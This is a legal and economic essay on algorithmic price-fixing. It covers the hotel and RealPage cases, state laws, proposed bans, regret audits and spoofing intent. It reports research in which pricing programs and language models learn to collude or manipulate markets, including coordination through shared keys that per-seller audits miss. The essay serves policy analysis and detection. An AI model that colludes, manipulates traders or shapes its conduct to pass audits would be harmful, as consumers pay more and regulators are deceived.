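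The comparison holds if the research firm tells each hotel about its customers, but it is weaker if the firm also uses each hotel's private booking data to advise its competitors. The guests had not alleged that Cendyn did this, and Bea noted that his analysis "might change" if they had. He also left open whether a hotel restrains trade by handing over its pricing decisions completely. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). The denial left the decision in force but did not endorse its reasoning.

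The Atlantic City guests kept their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other. A district court dismissed it, largely following the Nevada court's reasoning in the Las Vegas case. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal, so the case can continue. The Atlantic City and Las Vegas complaints differed in several ways.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the hotels | Claim dropped on appeal | Alleged |
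| One hotel's private data used to price another's rooms | Not alleged | Alleged |
| Share of recommended prices accepted | 90%, from Cendyn's marketing | 90%, said to include the defendants |
| Overriding a recommended price | Staff needed permission | Special override for "need and extreme circumstances", and hotels scored on its use |
| Years in which the hotels adopted the software | 2004 to 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
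| Outcome on appeal | Dismissal upheld | Dismissal reversed |

The Atlantic City guests alleged that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its private prices and occupancy figures, and that the software combined them to recommend prices to all the hotels. They also alleged that each hotel knew this and knew that the others knew it. According to the complaint, the hotels could follow the recommendations without fear that a competitor would undercut them. The Third Circuit found that these allegations could plausibly establish the rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves.

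The district court had faulted the guests for not explaining how the algorithm exchanged the data, but the Third Circuit said they could hardly explain Cendyn's proprietary software before discovery. It also rejected the argument that the hotels could not have acted in parallel because they signed up over a 14-year period, since the guests were challenging how the hotels used the software from 2018 onwards, not when they bought it. The hotels could override a price, but competitors who agree on prices break the law even if they sometimes depart from them.

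### What the hotel evidence can prove

Both complaints contained the 90% acceptance figure, so it cannot by itself explain why the cases came out differently. Bea thought a hotel might accept most recommendations because it trusted them or found them convenient. The Third Circuit thought 90% acceptance supported an inference of agreement, particularly when the software made overrides difficult. Both readings are reasonable, because hotels might accept 90% of the software's prices whether they had secretly agreed to follow it or had simply bought a good forecasting tool.

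Knowing which recommendations the hotels rejected would be more informative. A hotel that accepts a high recommended price even when it has many empty rooms and an expensive competitor next door is acting less independently than one that follows the software only when its advice looks sensible. After discovery, an expert could also run the software twice for the same hotel and night, once with the other hotels' private data and once without. The alleged pooling would matter much less if the recommended price barely changed. If the private data raised the price considerably, the guests would have evidence from the actual product, which is far more useful to them than a simulation of some other program.

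The price data are also inconclusive. The guests alleged that in 2022 the Atlantic City hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Together those changes would raise room revenue by about 19%. But US consumer prices rose by about 14% over the same three years, so after inflation the increase in room rates was closer to 9%. The figures for 2017 to 2019 support the guests' claim more strongly, because inflation was low and there was no pandemic. Over that period, occupancy fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%.

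The Third Circuit gave particular weight to the fact that these hotels have casinos. A casino-hotel with empty rooms has an extra reason to cut its room rates, because guests also gamble. The judges said that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for the hotels' failure to cut rates. That seems too strong before anyone has seen the hotels' records. Managers might have found that guests attracted by cheap rooms gambled very little. Still, the guests who sued needed only a plausible case at this stage, and they did not rely on prices alone. They alleged that a Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and that the company had led industry discussions on avoiding price wars.

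Lawyers disagree about how far the two appeals courts conflict. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes a potential conflict that could bring the issue to the Supreme Court. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) argues that the decisions are largely compatible because the plaintiffs alleged different things. Arnold & Porter seems right on the main point, because the Ninth Circuit never decided whether the Las Vegas hotels had agreed with each other, and it said that shared confidential data might matter. The Third Circuit disagrees more clearly with the Nevada district court, which had rejected the hub-and-spoke claim for lack of the same kind of evidence.

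Other courts have split too. Arnold & Porter lists decisions that let claims over rental software from RealPage and Yardi proceed, and a March 2026 decision in Illinois that dismissed a case against the travel-technology company Amadeus. Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) notes that several district courts had dismissed such claims before the Atlantic City ruling.

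The Third Circuit's reasoning still depends heavily on people and a shared service. The court borrowed an example from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. If a man named Bob may not collect every company's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either. Separately trained programs are more like two Bobs who have never met, each advising one company and watching the other company's prices. The court did not address whether those two companies would have agreed to anything.

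### What RealPage agreed to change

RealPage sells software that recommends apartment rents. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), which explains a proposed settlement with one of them, Willow Bridge, sets out two claims. The first is that landlords shared confidential information through RealPage for use in each other's pricing. The second is that, by adopting the software and using it as RealPage designed it, they agreed *with RealPage* to align their prices, understanding that the software would likely have this effect.

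The department's second claim challenges each landlord's own contract with RealPage, so it does not depend on landlords promising each other anything. Guests in Las Vegas made a similar challenge to each hotel's separate licence and lost, but here the landlords allegedly also agreed to supply private data that would influence their competitors' rents. A court could find that such a contract restrains competition even if it would allow a contract for ordinary pricing advice. Because of the settlements, the department has not had to prove this theory against RealPage at trial.

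Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported on 19 May that a federal judge had approved the RealPage settlement. The company did not admit wrongdoing. Under the terms in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), it has to change what data the software uses, how it presents recommendations and what RealPage's staff discuss with customers:

- **Live pricing.** The software may not use other owners' non-public data when it recommends a rent. There is a narrow exception for buildings with too little history of their own, which may borrow data from a building outside their metropolitan area.
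- **Training.** RealPage may train its models on other owners' non-public data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. It may use their *rent* data for just one model, which predicts whether tenants will renew after receiving an offer.
- **Geography.** The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state, which makes it harder to recover what is happening in one city's rental market.
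- **Product features.** RealPage may not discourage customers from overriding recommendations. If the software limits how far a recommended rent can move in a day, the limits must be the same for increases and decreases.
- **Meetings.** The company may not host discussions among its customers about pricing strategies, or about market trends drawn from non-public data.

RealPage also may not give competing buildings in the same metropolitan area the same artificial demand or supply curve. The company constructs such a curve without real transactions to estimate how renters respond to prices. A shared curve could push competing rents in the same direction even if no private information passed between the landlords. This is one of the few terms that cover shared design as well as shared data.

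A court-appointed monitor can inspect RealPage's code and model-training records. The monitor serves for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four. It does not require anyone to run the software for several competing landlords in a simulated market and check whether their rents rise together. The monitor could therefore audit the data and find full compliance without learning whether the recommendations still reduce competition.

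Under the settlement, RealPage may keep using public information, including competitors' advertised rents. That makes sense if the harm comes from sharing confidential information, and landlords would find it hard to set sensible rents without looking at the market. But the programs that Conjeaud and colleagues simulated colluded using only each other's current prices. RealPage's software might behave differently from those programs, but the settlement was not designed to test whether it does.

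The federal judgment does not end the litigation. WSOC-TV, a television station in Charlotte, reported that North Carolina's own case was continuing and that the landlord Greystar had agreed to pay $7 million to settle with several states. LivCor, another landlord, agreed to pay the same amount to nine states, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, proposed to settle with the federal government in July 2026. The terms would also bar the company's own pricing software from combining private data from the competing owners whose buildings it manages.

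### State laws that change what plaintiffs must show

Some states have adopted rules for shared pricing software instead of relying only on laws written for older kinds of cartel. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law, to cover any "common pricing algorithm". The bill defines this as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data, whether public or private, to influence prices or other commercial terms.

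AB 325 makes it illegal to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy. That changes little, since price-fixing conspiracies were already illegal in California. The law also bans using or distributing such an algorithm while coercing another person to adopt its recommended price. A software company that pressures a shop into following its recommendations could break this rule even if no competing shops had agreed with each other. The law does not define coercion, so courts will have to decide whether it covers milder pressure, such as the scores that Cendyn allegedly gave hotels for overriding prices.

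The bill's change to pleading rules may matter more. A plaintiff under the Cartwright Act must still state facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but need not state facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". In a case like the one in Atlantic City, a hotel could not win dismissal just by arguing that it might have chosen the software for its own reasons. The rule applies to all Cartwright Act complaints, including those that don't involve algorithms. Its effect may be smaller in federal court, where judges generally apply federal pleading rules even to state-law claims.

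AB 325 would make it easier to start a lawsuit over two shops that use the same language model to set prices. If the model uses competitors' prices, it could count as a common pricing algorithm. But unless someone coerced one of the shops, a plaintiff would still need to allege a plausible conspiracy, and choosing the same popular model is weak evidence of one. If the shops used different programs that each learned alone, the programs might not even meet the definition of a common pricing algorithm.

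New York went further for residential rents. Its law, in force since December 2025, applies to software that collects information such as rents or lease dates from at least two landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such software's recommendations can violate the law without communicating with another landlord. Plaintiffs can therefore focus on what the software does and what the landlord knew about it.

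In November 2025 RealPage challenged the New York law in *RealPage v. James*, a federal lawsuit against the state's attorney general. The company argued that recommendations based on public data are speech protected by the First Amendment. A ban that includes public data can reach more of the ways software might align rents, but its breadth is also a weakness because it covers market research of the kind Bea thought could help businesses compete.

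Connecticut's narrower law, in force since January 2026, bars landlords from setting rents with software that makes calculations from competitors' *non-public* data. This rule is easier for landlords to follow, because the supplier can say where its data come from, and it is less likely to restrict harmless advice. But it would not cover two programs that learned to collude by tracking advertised rents.

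In the cases from 2015 to 2026 described here, plaintiffs and prosecutors relied on agreements between people on prices or on competitors' use of a common service. None had to prove that separately trained programs had learned to collude, and no court had to decide how well a simulation predicts what such programs do in a real market. The Third Circuit cited economic research on pricing algorithms, including a study that found better demand forecasts can make undercutting more tempting. But it used the research as background, and the guests' case depended on their allegations about the hotels and Cendyn.

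## Proposals for algorithms that collude without any human agreement

Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argues that Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover collusion between pricing programs when managers adopted them independently. In the paper's example, the managers of two rival online bookshops each buy a program that learns to set prices, and neither knows about the other's purchase. The programs learn to collude, and both managers keep the software because they are pleased with the profits.

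The managers never communicated, so a plaintiff would lack the evidence courts usually require. They also never reached an agreement that such evidence could prove. Even if each manager later found out about the other's software, she could not have foreseen that the two programs would collude.

Harrington doubts that programs can agree to anything, so a company may not be responsible for its pricing program's conduct in the way it is for agreements its employees make. He cites the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man following a rulebook to answer questions written in Chinese. The man answers correctly without understanding the questions or his answers. A pricing program might likewise respond to a rival's prices without understanding that it is restricting competition. Philosophers still dispute Searle's argument, and it is less persuasive for a language model that writes notes about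 avoiding price wars than for a program that picks prices from a table of scores. But an agreement needs *mutual* understanding, so each program would also have to recognise that the other understood. Harrington thinks courts are unlikely to accept that programs can do this.

Some enforcers agree that there is a gap. In 2017 the Justice Department said that companies which independently adopt similar pricing algorithms are unlikely to be liable, even if their prices become more interdependent. Matthew Michaloski, an assistant attorney general in Utah, called fully autonomous collusion "a tricky one to do anything with" under federal or state antitrust law, as May (2026) reported in *Fully automated collusion out of US antitrust laws’ reach, Utah enforcer says*.

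### Turner and Posner on tacit collusion

Lawyers argued about collusion without communication long before companies used pricing software. In 1962 the law professor Donald Turner argued that courts had no workable remedy for it. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi illustrates the difficulty with a seller that cuts its price and doubles its sales. With 100 equal sellers, each rival loses about 1% of its customers and may not react, but with three, each rival loses half and has to respond. A sensible seller in a market with few sellers therefore considers its rivals' reactions before changing its price. A court could order the seller to ignore those reactions, but the seller would not know what price to charge instead, and the court might end up setting prices itself.

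Richard Posner, then also a law professor, replied in 1969 that tacit collusion could count as an agreement. If someone advertises a $10 reward for a lost dog, a stranger can accept the offer by returning the dog. In the same way, a seller can offer to collude by restricting its output, which raises the price, and its rivals can accept by doing the same. Sethi points out that Turner also thought companies could agree through their actions, so the two men disagreed mainly about what courts could usefully do. Posner later changed his mind, and as a federal appeals judge in 2015 he wrote that a company may lawfully raise its price in the hope that competitors will follow, provided it does not communicate with them about it.

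Collusion is also hard to prove in court because parallel prices can have innocent causes. Harrington warns that if parallel prices were enough for a conviction, competing companies might delay price cuts to avoid looking like a cartel. He argues that evidence of communication matters because it helps a court work out why managers set the prices they did. When a program sets the prices, investigators can examine the program instead.

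### A ban on rules that punish price cuts

Harrington defines collusion as companies keeping prices high through pricing rules that reward a rival for pricing high and punish it for cutting its price. High prices alone are not collusion under this definition. He proposes banning pricing algorithms that use such rules, whatever their owners knew or intended. An investigator could identify a banned algorithm by reading its code or by giving it market data and recording the prices it sets.

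Some rules are simple enough to draw as a graph. Each box contains a price, and the arrows show which box the program moves to after each price its rival might charge. A program that punishes forever has two boxes. It starts in the "high" box, moves to the "low" box when its rival charges a low price, and stays there. Harrington describes a 2005 simulation by Hanaki and co-authors, in which programs chose among the 26 distinct rules that need no more than two boxes. The four rules that did much better than the rest all started with a high price and answered a low price with a low one.

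An investigator can also work out the graph for a Q-learning program from its table of scores. In a market with two companies and two possible prices, the table has eight scores, one for each price in each of four situations. If the high price scores best only when both companies charged it last time, the program has learned to punish price cuts by charging the low price. A computer could just as easily check the larger tables in the experiments of Calvano and colleagues.

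Language models have no such table. Fish and colleagues gave each model 100 periods of past prices. Even if two companies had only 15 possible prices each, there would be 15²⁰⁰ possible histories. An investigator can test only a tiny sample, perhaps in pairs that differ only in whether the rival cut its price. Harrington also notes that a program may have changed since the period under investigation. Requiring companies to keep dated copies of their pricing programs would reduce this problem.

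To judge how well a ban separates harmful rules from harmless ones, Harrington uses a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(rule is flagged | rule is collusive) / P(rule is flagged | rule is competitive)

Suppose investigators flag 90% of collusive programs and 5% of competitive ones, a ratio of 18. If only 100 of 10,000 pricing programs are collusive, investigators would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 15% of the flagged programs would be collusive. They would therefore do better to test programs in markets where prices already look suspicious than to test every program in use.

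The hardest part is deciding which pricing rules to ban, because competing sellers also cut their prices when a rival does. Harrington tentatively suggests banning algorithms that exactly match a rival's price. In standard models of competition, a seller might respond to a rival's 10% price rise with a 5% rise, whereas cartels have often matched prices exactly. But Sethi notes that marketplaces such as Amazon and Walmart offer matching tools to ordinary sellers, so this ban could affect many small businesses. It could also miss learned collusion, since Calvano and colleagues' programs punished price cuts without always matching them.

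A better test would be whether a program cuts its price further, or for longer, than would be profitable if it ignored the effect on its rival's future prices. To apply it, an investigator would need to know the seller's code, its costs and how its customers respond to prices. Harrington acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether his approach is practical. He proposes simulating many markets, looking for features that appear only in collusive rules, and then running the simulations again with those features banned. This would show how often a ban hurts competition in simulated markets, though the errors could be different in real ones.

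### A tacit agreement found by testing

Sethi argues that courts could act without a new law. He cites cases in which they treated coordination as an agreement even though nobody had exchanged promises. In 1974, the estate agent John Foley hosted a dinner for competitors and announced that he was raising his commission from 6% to 7%. Several later did the same, and they were convicted of price-fixing. In the early 1990s, the Justice Department sued airlines that had used a shared database to signal future fares to one another. Travellers could not yet buy tickets at those fares, and an airline could postpone a rise until its rivals had matched it. The airlines settled and agreed to stop most advance announcements of fare increases.

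According to Sethi, each of these cases involved an avoidable practice that helped competitors coordinate and did little for customers. Courts could prohibit the practice without regulating prices. He argues that a collusive pricing program is also an avoidable practice, and that testing would solve the problems of proof and remedy that had led courts to tolerate tacit collusion. An expert could show how the program responds to price cuts, and a judge could then order the company to retrain or replace it.

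Sethi proposes that courts use a shortened version of the rule of reason. The plaintiff would present test results showing that the program rewards high prices and punishes price cuts. The company could respond that the program also has benefits, such as better forecasts of demand. The plaintiff would win by showing that a program that doesn't punish price cuts could provide the same benefits.

Maureen Ohlhausen's comparison between an algorithm and a man named Bob suggests the objection that if Bob may watch a rival's prices and respond to them, a program should be allowed to do the same. Sethi replies that two petrol station owners might use binoculars to read each other's prices, but nobody could tell from the binoculars whether the owners were competing or colluding. A program both reads the prices and contains the rule for responding to them, so an expert can test it and a court can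 ban the harmful part.

His reply explains why a court might treat programs differently from people, but it does not establish an agreement between the companies. Foley spoke to his competitors and the airlines sent each other signals, whereas two separately trained programs receive only prices that customers can also see. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp takes the narrower view that algorithmic collusion requires human participation and liability depends on what those people agreed to do. On that view, Sethi has a better argument for a new law than for reading the old one differently.

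The proposed remedies also need more testing. Sethi suggests preventing learning programs from using rivals' past prices, so that they cannot punish an earlier price cut. He would still let them respond to current prices, but the programs that Conjeaud and colleagues tested could collude using current prices alone. A rival's current price can reveal an earlier cut if the rival has not changed it since.

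A test might also mislead a court about what a program has learned. Sethi describes a game-playing program that seemed to have learned to collect a coin, which was always at the far end of the course. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and still ran to the far end. He uses the example to show that changing the conditions can reveal the rule a program follows. The example also shows why a pricing program that behaves well in one simulated market might not in another.

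### Section 5 and Amazon's Project Nessie

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition". The Federal Trade Commission can use it against a single company without proving an agreement. Harrington thinks that Section 5 could support his proposed ban and that the agency's experience with online privacy and data security would help it examine pricing software.

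The main obstacle is *Ethyl*, a 1984 appeals court decision about manufacturers of petrol additives. The court called an oligopoly, a market with few sellers, a "condition" and not a "method", so the FTC could not condemn companies just for charging similar high prices. Without a tacit agreement, the FTC had to show some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an intent to harm competition or the lack of a legitimate business reason.

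According to the FTC's complaint against Amazon, the company used an algorithm called Project Nessie to predict whether other online shops would follow a price increase. When the algorithm predicted that they would, Amazon raised the price, and if they did not follow, the algorithm reversed the increase. The FTC alleges that Nessie earned Amazon more than $1 billion in net profit from 2016 to 2018. The agency also alleges that Amazon turned the algorithm on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, keeping it off when regulators were paying closer attention.

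Amazon argued that Nessie involved only parallel pricing without an agreement. In September 2024 a federal judge let the FTC's claim proceed because the agency had alleged facts suggesting anticompetitive intent. Sethi reads the ruling as treating Nessie as one company's own conduct, which Section 5 covers only if the FTC can show such intent. The judge ruled only on whether the allegations were sufficient, not on whether they were true.

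Nessie is a much easier case than the two bookshops. Amazon allegedly built a tool to find prices that its rivals would follow, while the bookshop managers only asked their programs to increase profits. The FTC might have a stronger claim if a manager later learned from a test that her program punished price cuts and kept using it. The managers could also say that they bought the software for a legitimate reason, to price better, and the court in *Ethyl* gave little guidance on cases where software serves both purposes.

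Sethi adds that relying on Section 5 alone would leave enforcement to one agency, the FTC, since customers cannot sue under it. Private plaintiffs brought most of the early American cases about pricing algorithms. But Sherman Act plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, which would be harsh on a company that had no reason to suspect its software of colluding. An FTC order to change the program would be a milder first step.

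### Investigating the market or waiting for a case

British law has another tool that does not depend on an agreement. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can investigate a whole market if it reasonably suspects that some feature of the market is harming competition. The feature can be companies' conduct, even if it is lawful. If the investigation confirms the harm, the CMA can order companies to change their conduct or sell parts of their business.

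The Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, used this power against coordination in the cement industry. In 2014, after a two-year investigation, it concluded that the market's structure and the conduct of the three largest producers allowed them to coordinate. It required one producer to sell a cement plant, restricted the publication of recent sales data, and banned general letters telling customers about price increases. It did not have to prove that the producers had formed a cartel.

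The CMA could similarly order sellers to change pricing programs that had learned to collude, or limit how quickly those programs received rivals' prices. But a market investigation does not punish past behaviour or compensate customers, so companies have less reason to check their software before anyone complains. An investigation also requires evidence about an actual market, so an experiment with simulated shops could help the CMA decide where to look but could not by itself justify an order.

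Another option is to wait. Michaloski said that legislation might be appropriate once people could credibly observe autonomous collusion in the real world. Lawmakers would then know more about the software involved. A statute written for Q-learning in 2018, for example, might have fitted language models badly.

Harrington objects that judges would have to develop rules in a hurry while the collusion continued, and that their mistakes might bind later courts. Investigators are also unlikely to recognise the first real case unless they can test the programs behind suspicious prices. Waiting makes more sense if regulators already have the power to obtain pricing software and the staff to examine it. May reports that Emily Chissell, a former senior CMA official, said both businesses and enforcers would need to "get into the weeds of the algorithms".

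### Auditing a seller's regret

Several of these proposals depend on a reliable test for collusion. The test that Calvano and colleagues used forces one program to cut its price, and it requires working copies of both programs. Another test uses a seller's records to calculate its regret, the extra profit it could have made against the same rival prices.

For *n* periods, Hartline defines regret per period as

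Regret = (1/*n*) × [maxₚ Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*p*) − Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ)]

Here *p*ᵢ is the price the seller charged in period *i*, and *u*ᵢ(*p*) is the profit it would have made in that period at price *p*. The first sum is the total profit the seller would have made by charging the best single price in every period. The second is the total profit it actually made.

Suppose two shops compete for ten customers, who all buy from the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices are equal. Each item costs the shops £4. The first shop can charge £6, £8 or £10, and over three periods it charges the same prices as its rival.

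| Period | Price charged by both shops | First shop's profit at £6 | At £8 | At £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 | £20 | £40 | £30 |
| 2 | £10 | £20 | £40 | £30 |
| 3 | £6 | £10 | £0 | £0 |

The first shop earns £30 + £30 + £10 = £70. If it had charged £8 throughout, it would have earned £80, so its regret is (£80 − £70) / 3, or about £3.33 per period.

The calculation deliberately ignores how the rival would have reacted to a price cut, so the profit that colluding shops give up by not undercutting each other counts as regret. A shop that competes well each period should have little regret.

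But comparing the shop's prices with a single fixed price can miss collusion. Suppose both shops had charged £10 in period 1 and £6 in periods 2 and 3. The first shop would have earned £50, more than it would have earned at any fixed price, so it would pass the test. But it could have earned £10 more by charging £8 in period 1.

*Calibrated regret*, also called swap regret, deals with this by allowing a different replacement for each price. An auditor might replace every £10 price with £8 and leave every £6 price alone. In the three periods in the table, this change would raise the shop's profit from £70 to £90, which is a calibrated regret of about £6.67 per period. In the second example, the calibrated regret would be £3.33, so the shop would no longer pass.

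In papers from 2024 and 2025, Hartline and his co-authors proposed audits based on calibrated regret. An auditor checks each seller's records separately and treats the seller as non-collusive if its regret is low enough. The auditor doesn't need to read the code, find an agreement or work out what anyone intended. If every seller's calibrated regret falls towards zero, their prices settle into a *correlated equilibrium*, in which no seller can gain by systematically replacing one of its prices with another. Hartline also reports that a rival that plans ahead can exploit programs that have low regret only against fixed prices, and that low calibrated regret protects against this.

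Companies could design programs to pass the test. Hartline describes one method, exponential weights, which chooses a price more often if it would have earned more in the past. Its expected regret per period is at most 2*h*√(ln *k* / *n*), where *h* is the highest possible profit in a period, *k* the number of prices and *n* the number of periods. With 15 prices and 10,000 periods, the limit is about 3.3% of *h*. If prices change every hour, 10,000 periods take about 14 months. A shop would probably need longer, because the formula assumes that the shop learns what every price would have earned, not just the one it charged. The formula also covers only regret against a fixed price, though computer scientists can convert such programs into ones with low calibrated regret.

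An auditor, like the shop, has to work out how much the shop would have sold at prices it did not charge. Random price changes help show how customers respond to different prices. Hartline shows that programs that never randomise cannot guarantee low regret in every market, so a program designed to pass the audit may already randomise and produce some of the data the auditor needs.

Auditors would also have to verify costs independently, because a shop could overstate its costs to make a high price look like its best choice. If the shop in the example falsely claimed that each item cost it £7, its apparent profit would be £15 when both shops charged £10, compared with £10 if it had undercut at £8.

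High regret does not prove collusion either, because a shop may have poor software, or a supermarket may sell milk cheaply to attract customers who then buy other things. An auditor could avoid some of these false positives by checking whether a *lower* price would have been more profitable, since collusion makes prices too high. Even then, a high regret score would be a better reason to investigate a seller than to fine it.

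### Coordination that looks competitive

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes coordination that audits of individual companies can miss. In the auctions it covers, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Suppose two bidders each choose amounts spread evenly between £0 and £100. If they choose independently, the higher bid averages about £67. If they always choose the same random amount, it averages £50. The seller receives about £17 less per auction on average, although each bidder's bids, viewed separately, look the same in both cases.

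An auditor can't detect this collusion from one bidder's history, however much data it contains, because only the relationship between the two bidders' bids has changed. Xu and colleagues show that bidders can coordinate without communicating if they use a shared secret key to generate the same random numbers. Bidders that use the same language model may also coordinate unintentionally, because the model tends to respond similarly to the same public information.

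Xu and colleagues ran simulated auctions with 20 language models, giving each model three sets of instructions. Two copies of the same model tended to bid high or low together, even after the researchers accounted for the information an auditor could see. The correlation was small, about 0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Pairs of different models showed almost no correlation.

Measuring regret may not reveal this coordination either. Honest bidders also make unexplained choices, so they have some regret, which an auditor has to tolerate. In simulations, coordinated bidders had no more regret than honest ones, so a test lenient enough to pass honest bidders would also pass coordinated ones. This result depends on the honest bidders' choices being noisy mistakes, and Xu and colleagues have not proved that it holds in general.

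Shoppers could lose out in a similar way. If two shops each chose prices spread evenly between £10 and £20, customers who always bought from the cheaper one would pay about £13.33 on average if the shops chose independently, but £15 if their prices always moved together. But Xu and colleagues did not study shops, and this example does not show that two shops would profit from such pricing or keep it up. Their work therefore gives good reason to compare sellers with each other, but not to abandon regret audits for retail prices.

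Comparing sellers is also difficult, because honest companies often respond to the same events. Xu and colleagues examined real auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and found that many pairs of bidders already moved closely together. They also found that 40 apparently separate bidders belonged to only 23 operators. They recommend counting the independent decision-makers in a market. For pricing software, a regulator could start by asking competing sellers which models and suppliers they use.

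### Making collusion unprofitable

Sethi also suggests including the expected penalty for collusion in the reward that a learning program tries to maximise. Suppose again that each of two firms earns 50 per period by colluding, or 100 once by undercutting before profits fall to zero. If colluding costs a firm an expected penalty *f* in every period, the condition for collusion to last becomes

δ ≥ (100 − 50 + *f*) / 100

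With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the penalty must exceed 40 per period to make undercutting more profitable. If auditors detect collusion in only one period out of ten, each fine must exceed 400, or eight periods of collusive profit, though better detection would allow smaller fines.

Penalising a pricing program for every high price would amount to price control, and could discourage a seller from raising prices when its costs go up. Penalising only retaliation avoids that, but only if the test can distinguish retaliation from an ordinary competitive response. A program trained against a flawed test may learn to collude in a way the test misses.

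Language models pose a different difficulty because a shop that uses one usually cannot control its training. The shop could describe the penalty in its instructions, but the model might overreact and charge too little, as GPT-5-mini did when Keppo and colleagues told it to avoid collusion. Regulators could instead fine the shop and let it choose a different model or better instructions. Before relying on such fines, regulators would need to check that prices settle near the competitive level and that shops are not also fined for software that is imperfect but does not collude.

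## Intent and knowledge when a machine chooses the act

Criminal courts, and many civil ones, have to consider a defendant's state of mind because it can determine whether an act is an offence or an accident. The usual American definitions come from the Model Penal Code, published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A person acts with *purpose* if she wants the result and with *knowledge* if she is practically certain that it will follow. She acts *recklessly* if she is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway. She is *negligent* if she fails to notice a risk that she should have noticed, but negligence is not enough for most serious offences.

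Suppose a trading firm's program learns by trial and error to mislead other traders. The firm wanted profit and would have been just as happy to earn it honestly, so misleading people was not its purpose. Nobody there was practically certain what the program would learn. If the managers had never heard of a program learning to mislead traders, they were not aware of the risk either. The program chose the misleading orders, but a court cannot convict it.

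That result depends on what the managers had heard, so a test can change it. Managers also can't protect themselves by deliberately staying ignorant. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that *wilful blindness* counts as knowledge when a person believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who cancels a safety test because she expects a bad result may meet that standard, but one who never thought of testing does not.

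### Orders that a trader never wants filled

Spoofing is a form of market manipulation that depends on the trader's intent. Suppose a trader wants to buy ten futures contracts cheaply. She posts an order to sell 200. Other traders see what looks like a rush to sell and lower their prices. She buys her ten contracts and cancels the large order before anyone accepts it.

Congress banned spoofing in the futures markets in 2010 and defined it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A ban on all cancellations would have been unworkable because market makers, the firms that constantly offer both to buy and to sell, withdraw most of their orders as prices move. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, said in 2013 that recklessness is not enough to count as spoofing.

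Michael Coscia was the first person convicted under the ban, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Coscia* (2017). He had hired a programmer to write two trading programs, which earned him about $1.4 million over about ten weeks in 2011. The programs placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other. They cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, when the small order went through, or when anyone began to fill a large one.

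Prosecutors proved intent largely from this design. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market. The trading records were consistent with this, since about 36% of the small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange were filled, compared with 0.08% of the large ones. Coscia argued that many lawful orders also cancel automatically, such as orders that expire unless filled at once. The court replied that traders who use those orders want a trade if their conditions are met, whereas Coscia never wanted the large orders filled. His rule about partial fills is especially hard to explain innocently, because it withdrew an order just as it began to fill.

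### The same orders without the instructions

Suppose a firm tells a learning program only to maximise profit, and the program arrives at Coscia's pattern by itself. The trading records would look the same, but no programmer could testify about a decoy, and nobody would have written a rule about partial fills. Prosecutors would have to show that a person at the firm understood the pattern and let it continue. That person would be in much the same position as Coscia, who did not place each order by hand either. Prosecutors would have no comparable case for the weeks before anyone understood the pattern.

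An expert could still look for something like intent in the program. The program chooses to place an order and to cancel it in separate steps, so it may have no plan to cancel when it places the order. But Q-learning scores also count later profits, so if placing the order scores well only because the program can cancel it later, the score already reflects a plan to cancel.

That test would also catch honest market makers, who could not afford to post orders they were unable to withdraw. A better test is whether the order is profitable because other traders react to it. Suppose a large order earns the program $20 by moving the price, and has a 1% chance of an unwanted fill that costs $500. The order is worth $20 − $5 = $15 on average. In a simulated market where nobody reacts, it loses $5 on average, so a program trained there should learn not to place it. A market maker's order would still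 be worth placing, because its profit comes from being filled.

The expert would have to retrain the program in the altered market rather than just move it there, because a program can keep doing what it learned after the reason for doing it is gone. Hal Ashton's *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022) offers definitions that a court could apply to programs that are given a broad goal and find their own means. No legislature has adopted such a definition for spoofing, and a positive result from the expert's test would still not settle which person, if any, is guilty.

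### Trading programs that found manipulation

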